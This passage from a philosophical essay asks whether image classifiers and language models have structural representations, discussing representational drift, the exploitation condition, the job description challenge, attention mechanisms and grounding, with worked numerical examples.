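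For real classifiers, the best evidence is about whether classes stay separable. In *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 until their accuracy levelled off, then continued training them on two of the ten classes. With ordinary training, the last hidden layer hardly drifted. However, *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) reports that in a simple linear network, the random choice of training examples is enough to cause drift. Adding dropout to the convolutional networks produced substantial drift, which matched drift in the visual cortex of mice more closely than the drift from any other kind of noise Aitken, Garrett and colleagues tried.

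Despite the drift, the network's output weights turned by only 2.6° over five epochs. The activation vectors moved almost at right angles to those weights, so the class scores barely changed. Drift in unit 2 would likewise not affect our animal probe, 10h₁ − 4, because the probe doesn't use that unit. The direction of the drift may be due to chance, since in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost any other. We can't tell from this experiment whether similarities between classes persisted, because it had only two classes and so only one distance between them.

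### Readers that adapt

Deitch and colleagues mention two ways for a brain to cope with drift. The activity may drift only in directions that don't affect later areas, or the later areas may adjust to the drift.

The first case is not a problem for the stability account. We can say that the vehicle is only the part of the vector that affects later processing, and that part does recur. The mouse data that Aitken and colleagues analysed are roughly like this. Linear classifiers trained on different sessions pointed 57° apart on average, but each worked almost as well on the other session's data as on its own.

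A fixed decoder doesn't always work. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes an experiment by Driscoll and colleagues on mice trained to run a T-shaped maze. Decoders trained on one day's activity in the parietal cortex became progressively less accurate on later days, although the mice's performance didn't decline. A decoder trained at the start of Braun and colleagues' simulations also soon failed.

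Suppose the small network's hidden units gradually exchange roles and the output weights change to match. Cats still lead to the output "cat", and we can say that the hidden state keeps its content because it keeps its place between the two. I think this rescues tracking, but not the original stability proposal. The whole route from cats to the label recurs, but the pattern in the hidden layer does not, so content depends partly on how the output weights read that layer. This fits Shea's view, which already bases the content of hidden clusters on the outputs they help to produce.

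It also matters how the reader is updated. If people keep supplying correct labels, these keep the output tied to cats, as they did in training. A reader without labels might instead update its cat centroid each week to the average of whatever it last classified as a cat. If that included a few foxes, the centroid would move towards the foxes, and more foxes may be classified as cats the following week. The state would then no longer track cats, even though the output would still be "cat".

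Stable distances would help such a reader. Suppose that after the swap it has found the new centroids for cat and dog, at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.7). The truck centroid must still be 0.81 from the first and 0.61 from the second, so it is at either (0.3, 0.1) or (1.0, 0.8), and a single photograph of a truck would probably show which. After the rescaling, the old distances would mislead the reader. So similarities could help a system keep track of things even if they don't determine what its states are about. WashU's *Neurons in visual cortex of the brain ‘drift’ over time* describes a study in which physicists used all the recorded neurons together to decode a mouse's responses to a movie clip across several weeks. The physicists don't know whether the areas that receive signals from the visual cortex do anything similar.

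## Whether the network uses its similarity structure

After two hidden units swap roles, a reader that has stored the old distances can use them to find the truck centroid again, but an ordinary classifier contains no such reader. The distances between its centroids may match human ratings without that match affecting anything the network does. Most defenders of structural accounts therefore require that the system exploit the match. Roughly, the relations among its states must affect its processing, and their match with relations in the world must help explain why it succeeds.

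### The exploitation condition

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams repeats an example from Shea. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and by chance those differences might match some relation among the things around a person. An observer could then use the colours as a map, but the brain couldn't, because none of its processes takes the difference in colour between two neurons as an input.

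Following Shea, Williams divides exploitation into two parts. Causal sensitivity means later processing responds to the relations among the internal states, which rules out the coloured neurons. Success relevance means the system does well at its task because those relations match relations in the world. Suppose the distances among points in a frog's activation space happened to match the distances among asteroids in a distant galaxy. The frog's brain might respond to the distances in its own activation space, but the match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

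*Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, 2017) explains the condition in terms of interventions. It calls structural similarity the "fuel of success", meaning that changing how closely the internal structure resembles its target would change how well the system does. For example, if a street map shows a bridge in the wrong place, people who follow it get lost, and a corrected edition helps them. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) also requires success to depend on the degree of similarity.

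In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga uses this idea as a test. We weaken the match between the two sets of relations, without changing each state's connection with the world, and see whether the system does worse. This restriction is important for classifiers because any classifier would do worse if we stopped cats from producing the cat state, whether or not it used the distances between its states.

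### Nearness in the output layer

The best candidate for exploitation in a classifier is the step from the last hidden layer to the class scores. Under neural collapse, the highest score goes to the class with the nearest centroid. The same can be true without collapse if the weights match the centroids and the biases make up for differences in their lengths. The score for class k is wₖ · h + bₖ, where h is the activation vector, wₖ the output weights for the class and bₖ its bias. If we expand the squared distance from h to the class centroid mₖ and multiply it by −½, we get a quantity that is higher for nearer centroids:

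−½|h − mₖ|² = mₖ · h − ½|mₖ|² − ½|h|²

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect their order. The rest is a linear score with weights mₖ and bias −½|mₖ|². An output layer with those weights and biases therefore ranks the classes exactly by nearness. The ranking stays the same if we multiply all the weights and biases by one positive number, or add the same vector to every class's weights.

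If the small network has such an output layer, these are its scores for the fox, whose vector is (0.85, 0.25):

| Class | Weights | Bias | Score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.9, 0.2) | −0.425 | 0.390 | 0.005 |
| Dog | (0.7, 0.4) | −0.325 | 0.370 | 0.045 |
| Truck | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.050 | 0.110 | 0.565 |

Each score is 0.3925 minus half the squared distance. The biases matter because the centroids have different lengths. Without the biases, the average dog vector would score 0.71 for "cat" and 0.65 for "dog".

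This output layer is causally sensitive to a vector's similarity to the class centroids, since moving the vector towards the cat centroid and away from the others raises the score for "cat" relative to the rest. But a feedforward layer holds only one activation vector at a time, so the fox's vector and the cat centroid are never both present in it. The output weights take the centroid's place. The layer therefore compares two representations only if those weights count as a representation.

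Training can produce weights that don't match the centroids. In the rescaled network, we multiplied unit 2's activation by 5 and divided its outgoing weights by 5. A photograph that used to produce (0.6, 0.28) was nearest to the dog centroid and was labeled "dog". It now produces (0.6, 1.4), which is closer to the cat centroid (0.50 away) than to the dog centroid (0.61 away), but it is still labeled "dog". The two networks always give the same answers, but the rule "choose the nearest centroid" correctly describes only the original output layer.

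*How Causal Abstraction Underpins* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a general way to assess such descriptions. It argues that whether a system carries out a computation over representations depends on whether its causal structure matches that of the computation. We can test the nearest-centroid rule as a hypothesis about a particular network by setting the hidden vector to chosen values and checking whether the output changes as the rule predicts. A few well-chosen vectors can be enough to refute it.

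### What the distances between classes do

Even an output layer that ranks classes by their nearness to the current vector does not compare the classes with each other. The distance between the cat and dog centroids could still affect which errors the network makes.

Suppose the vectors for each class are normally distributed around its centroid, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each unit, and the network chooses the nearest centroid. A cat's vector ends up nearer to another centroid if it strays more than halfway there. If the two centroids are d apart, the probability of this equals the probability that a normally distributed number falls more than d/0.2 standard deviations below its mean. The table compares the original arrangement with one that exchanges the dog and truck centroids and one that places all three centroids 0.7 from each other.

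| Arrangement | Cats nearer to the dog centroid | Cats nearer to the truck centroid |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 0.003% |
| Dog and truck exchanged | 0.003% | 7.9% |
| All equally far apart | 0.02% | 0.02% |

When the original network mislabels a cat, it almost always labels it "dog", because the cat and dog centroids are close together.

But the arrangement fails Artiga's test. Swapping the dog and truck centroids, along with their output weights, ruins the match with human ratings because it puts cats close to trucks. If the classes are equally common, the swap leaves the overall error rate unchanged. Making the centroids equidistant removes the match and greatly reduces errors, so that the network misclassifies fewer than one cat in 2,000. The exploitation condition requires the closeness of cats and dogs to explain the network's success, but it instead explains some of the network's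 failures.

The result would be different if some mistakes were worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for calling a cat a dog and 10 for calling it a truck. The average penalty per cat is then 0.08 in the original arrangement and 0.79 after the exchange, so the match with similarity helps. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between wrong answers in this way. Even with unequal penalties, equidistant centroids would do best, at 0.003 points per cat, so matching similarity helps only if the layer can't keep every class far from the others.

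Similar classes may end up close together for reasons unrelated to whether the network uses that closeness. Artiga discusses the primary visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that these cells need strong connections, and shorter connections use less energy. If that is the only reason, we could move a cell without changing its connections and vision would work just as well. In a classifier, cats and dogs may be close simply because similar photographs tend to produce similar activations.

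Mallory mentions in *Representation in LLMs* that an orderly arrangement of states can limit errors even if the network doesn't process the relations between them. If neighbouring states have similar contents, a little noise in the state causes only a small error in the content.

Similarity seems more important when a network labels new photographs, because a new cat gets the right label if its vector lands among those of the training cats. But the vector only has to land on the same side of the boundaries. If we moved every new cat's vector to a random point within the region labelled "cat", the distances among the cats would no longer reflect how alike they are, but every label would still be correct. If we scattered the vectors across the whole space, the labels would be wrong. An indicator theorist would predict that failure too, because cats would no longer reliably produce the cat state.

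This result fits the description of basic deep networks in Shea's (2021) *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*. Shea says they learn to turn certain regions of input into certain outputs, and to a first approximation, learning the right output for one region doesn't help the network find the right output for another. The network that Braun and colleagues edited to draw elephants is further evidence, since it still gave every training picture the same label as before. Their other edited networks were more vulnerable to noise because their activations and weights were larger, not because the distances no longer matched anything.

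A more direct experiment would train two groups of classifiers with an extra penalty that pushes the distances between centroids towards human ratings in one group and away from them in the other. The groups would need equally large weights and average distances. If the first group then labelled new photographs more accurately, the match with human ratings would be contributing to that accuracy.

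### Systems that compare their states

Other systems do compute similarity. Anna's phone unlocks only if a new embedding is close enough to the stored one. If we rearranged the embeddings so that two photographs of Anna were far apart, she couldn't unlock her phone. The phone therefore passes Artiga's test, although it checks only whether the distance is below a threshold.

The game-playing systems that Shea discusses use the degree of similarity as well. They add a memory to a deep network and store each state of the game along with the reward that followed. To judge a new state, they find the most similar stored states and average their rewards, giving more similar states more weight. Suppose one stored state has a similarity of 0.9 to the current one and led to a win, while another has 0.3 and led to a loss. The estimated chance of winning is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If the similarities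 didn't match real similarities between situations in the game, the estimates would be poor and the systems would lose more often.

Artiga describes a similar method in bees. A bee that finds food near a landmark stores a view of the scene, and later flies in whatever direction reduces the difference between the stored view and the current one. The bee and the game-playing system each have a stored state, a current state and a process that compares them, whereas an ordinary classifier has only the current state and its weights.

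### Whether structural representations are a separate kind

The exploitation condition is also supposed to separate structural representations from indicators. This matters because of William Ramsey's "job description challenge", which requires a representation to have content and also to do the job of a representation within its system (Facchin, *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*). Indicators such as the sensor in Ramsey's automatic tap seem to fail the second requirement because they just pass an effect along.

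Maps are representations if anything is, so a state that works like a map would meet the challenge. From Gładziejewski's work, Facchin takes four conditions that street maps satisfy:

1. The representation has a structure similar to its target's.
2. The system exploits that similarity to guide its actions towards the target.
3. The system can use the representation without being in contact with the target.
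4. The system can detect errors in the representation.

A feedforward classifier fails at least the last two. It can't produce its cat state without an input, and after training nothing in it checks whether a label was right.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that indicators and structural representations differ in kind, using a thermostat as an example. Its metal strip gets longer as the room warms, so the order of the lengths matches the order of the temperatures. But the thermostat would work just as well with a strip that was shortest when the room was mild, longer when it was hot and longest when it was cold, as long as each length was connected to the right furnace setting. An indicator can therefore do its job without resembling its target, while a map with scrambled distances is useless. By this argument, the centroids of an ordinary classifier are indicators, like the thermostat's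 strip, because exchanging two of them along with their output weights has no effect on overall accuracy.

Nirshberg and Shapiro reply that indicators are the simplest structural representations. They imagine a scale whose spring stretches one centimetre for every gram. A second spring stretches only for every two grams, a third for every four, and so on, up to a spring that stretches once, at 100 kilograms. The last spring is an on–off indicator, but it differs from the first only in how finely it measures, and there is no obvious point in the series where the resemblance stops. They also argue that once we know how the scrambled thermostat uses its lengths, we can find an order among them that matches the temperatures.

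That reply makes resemblance too easy to find, because any working set of indicators will have the kind of order it relies on. The order comes from the wiring, which was set up to give the right result for each length. Another of their points is harder to dismiss. Any structure resembles many things, so structural theorists decide which of them it represents by looking at how a system uses the structure. Indicator theorists also appeal to use or function to decide what an indicator represents, so it is unclear what advantage resemblance gives.

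Facchin agrees that indicators have structure and argues that they must also exploit some of it. If a room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip in its thermostat must go through the corresponding states in the same order and at the same times. Otherwise the strip will at some point be in the wrong state, and the furnace will do the wrong thing. So every working indicator depends on a similarity between the sequence of its own states and the sequence of states it indicates. Facchin concludes that since indicators fail the job description challenge, structural representations fail it too.

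A classifier's states have this similarity too. If we show it a cat, a dog and another cat, it goes through the cat state, the dog state and the cat state again. But it processes each photograph separately, so its answer to the second doesn't depend on the first, and no part of the network responds to the order. The sequences are similar because the network classifies each photograph correctly, but it doesn't use the similarity to do so. Shea's version of the condition requires some component to respond to the relation, so on that version Facchin's argument fails for classifiers.

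Artiga thinks the two sides mean different things by "exploiting a structure". The table lists five definitions, each of which adds a requirement to the one before.

| Added requirement | Artiga's example | Feedforward classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system uses its individual states successfully | A cricket's cell that turns on when it hears a bat | Yes |
| The system also relies on relations between the states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar | Not on the distances between centroids |
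| Some component responds to the relations | Neurons that detect when two others fire together | Only if the output weights count as a state |
| The system performs various mathematical operations on the states | A bee's comparison of a stored view with the current one | It multiplies and adds, but only to score classes |
| The system can work without current input | A rat's preview of a route before running it | No |

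The cricket's cell doesn't meet the second definition. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when a bat is near, and a drug raises that to 100 times. The drug changes the relation between the two states, but the cricket escapes just as well. The bee's association meets the definition. If a child paints the flowers in a garden pink, the local bees learn to link pink with nectar, and the link becomes useless when the paint comes off. Bees near a sunflower field learn a link with yellow that keeps working because it corresponds to a lasting connection in the world.

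Artiga's diagnosis is convincing. Critics such as Morgan, Nirshberg and Shapiro are right about the weakest definition, while defenders usually have a stronger one in mind. But Artiga doubts that any of the five definitions can do everything defenders want. Very simple mechanisms meet the weaker definitions. Under the stronger ones, the extra features, such as working without input, may be what makes a state look like a representation, and those features don't reliably occur together.

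### How the next stage consumes a state

Even if structure is optional, we need evidence that a state functions as a representation. In *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) proposed standards for such evidence that draw on Shannon's information theory. In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, Krakauer and Ramsey (2026) reply that researchers usually show only that neurons respond reliably to certain stimuli, which isn't evidence of representation at all. They accept that minds have representations at a higher level, but doubt that anyone has shown that neurons have them.

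Sprevak and Fallon say they would treat such a state as a mere causal mediator, like the tap's sensor, unless there were evidence of what higher-level operations do with it.

In a classifier, the consumer is the output layer, which turns any vector of the right length into a set of probabilities and does nothing else. The state seems to do nothing here that a causal mediator couldn't do. The case for representation would be stronger if several later processes used the same state for different purposes. For example, a larger system might use the cat state to write a caption, count the animals in a scene and decide whether to open a cat flap. If changing the state altered all three in ways that made sense for a cat, the hypothesis that it stands for a cat would explain more than a separate causal explanation for each.

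This standard is stricter than the one many engineers use. Baker and colleagues distinguish information in a usable format from information a system actually uses. A rat's brain might encode the texture of a maze's walls in a form that a linear probe could read, even though the rat ignores the texture and looks for food. Likewise, the distances between a classifier's centroids could carry information that an investigator can read easily but the network never uses.

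Kenneth Aizawa, whose view Sprevak and Fallon also summarize, has a different objection to the focus on reliable responses. Scientists often infer unobserved states because these would best explain what they observe, and Aizawa thinks they can justify neural representations in the same way. That approach is less useful for a classifier, because we can measure its every state and calculate what it will do. We therefore have reason to attribute representations to the network only if they explain why it succeeds.

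### World or text

Language models make the exploitation condition harder to apply because they may never have had any input except text. Williams retells a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to pose as one islander when replying to the other. It has never seen a coconut, so it is hard to explain how any of its internal states could be about coconuts.

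Researchers have found structure in language models that matches structure in the world. In one study that Williams cites, the similarities among models' vectors for colour words modestly matched the similarities among the colours themselves. In another, activity along certain directions followed the order of historical events. Williams warns that such a match could be a coincidence or a side effect. For example, people use "turquoise" and "navy" in ways that reflect what the colours look like. If a model exploited only the match between its states and those patterns of use, its states might match the colours too, even though the model did not exploit that second match.

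The best evidence of causal sensitivity that Williams finds comes from Merullo and colleagues, who studied how models name capital cities. At certain layers, a model adds a vector to its current state, which changes the likely answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector to the state for China, the model moved towards "Beijing". The intervention often raised the rank of the right city without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

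This is sensitivity to an offset, which is different from a distance. Suppose the states for Poland and Warsaw are (1, 5) and (3, 5). The offset is (2, 0) and the distance is 2. Adding (0, 2) to the state for Poland would move it just as far, but to (1, 7), which isn't the state for Warsaw. Williams leaves open whether language models are also sensitive to distance.

Success relevance depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams decides between the tasks by looking at which outcomes training reinforced. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next piece of text, whether or not it is true. In later training with human feedback, people rate the model's answers partly for what they mean, so a structure that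 matches the world could help explain why the model succeeds. Williams concludes that language models might represent the world, but only if experiments show that they exploit such a structure for a task of this kind.

An image classifier is in a better position with respect to its task, because the people who label its photographs look at the animals in them. But what holds for capitals need not hold for distances. On Williams's view, we would have no reason to say that a classifier's centroids represent the similarities among cats, dogs and trucks unless matching those similarities helped it label the photographs. Its individual states could still represent those classes in some other way.

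### Attention

Mallory argues that language models built on the transformer design have an operation that can exploit relations, namely attention. For each position in a text, the model calculates a query vector and a key vector from the current activation vector. The product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much information passes between them. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the activation vectors and Q and K are learned weight matrices, the score is

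(Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ)

Suppose a model is processing "its" in "the cat sat on the rug and licked its paw". The query for "its" is (1, 0.5), and the keys for "cat" and "rug" are (2, 1) and (0, 1). The dot products of the query with these keys are 2.5 and 0.5. If we ignore the other words and a scaling factor, the softmax function turns these scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the model takes most of the information from "cat". The query and keys are activation vectors present at the same time, and the dot products between them determine how much information the model takes from each word.

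Mallory contrasts this with a recurrent network that compresses all its input so far into one hidden vector. Such a network has no operation for computing relations between the vectors of separate words. Mallory concludes that the two designs can represent different things even if the same information is available in both.

Attention clearly meets the requirement of causal sensitivity, but not for the distances that RSA measures. The matrices Q and K can stretch some directions and ignore others. The attention score between "cat" and "its" can also depend on which one supplies the query, whereas the distance between them is the same in both directions. To find out what relation a model uses, an investigator should therefore compare queries with keys and not just activation vectors with each other. Causal sensitivity doesn't establish success relevance, since an attention score may not correspond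 to anything in the world that matters for the task.

Some image classifiers use attention too. A Vision Transformer compares patches of one picture, so it might relate an ear to a tail and could form structural representations of how the parts of a cat fit together. But its attention doesn't compare the cat with the dogs and trucks it saw in training, so it doesn't support the claim that the state for "cat" gets its content from its distance to the states for "dog" and "truck".

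Mallory doesn't expect a network to have only one kind of representation. Some representational vehicles may be directions in activation space and others may be relations. Some codes are purely nominal, such as the arbitrary numbers that stand for pieces of text. A classifier's output units are nominal by that standard, because swapping the units for "dog" and "truck" changes nothing as long as we also swap their labels.

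### Content without senses

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can represent the world without senses or a body, and their argument doesn't depend on similarity. They think that only one of the five things people call "grounding" is relevant, namely referential grounding, which connects a state with something in the world. Connecting words with sensory images, for instance, only connects one representation with another. A state has referential grounding if it carries information about something in the world through suitable causal relations, and if a selection process has given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet both conditions, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text, and training can select states for the information they carry.

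In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Williams points out a difficulty for theories that rely on information, which is that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby.

An image classifier avoids much of this difficulty. A cat is usually one of the causes of a cat photograph, and training keeps the states that help to produce the right label. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right about language models, there is even less reason to deny that a classifier's cat state represents cats, and this needn't depend on the distances between its centroids. The problems with functions remain, though, including whether the state's function concerns cats or only things with pointed ears.

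Nina Poth and Annika Schuster question whether all these researchers mean the same thing by "representation". According to Sprevak and Fallon, Poth and Schuster argue that the concept in AI differs fundamentally from those in cognitive science and the philosophy of science with respect to content, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. If they are right, the fact that engineers call every hidden pattern a representation is no evidence that any classifier has states with content. Some classifiers may still have such states, and Harding's tests apply a concept closer to the philosophers' one to the same hidden layers.
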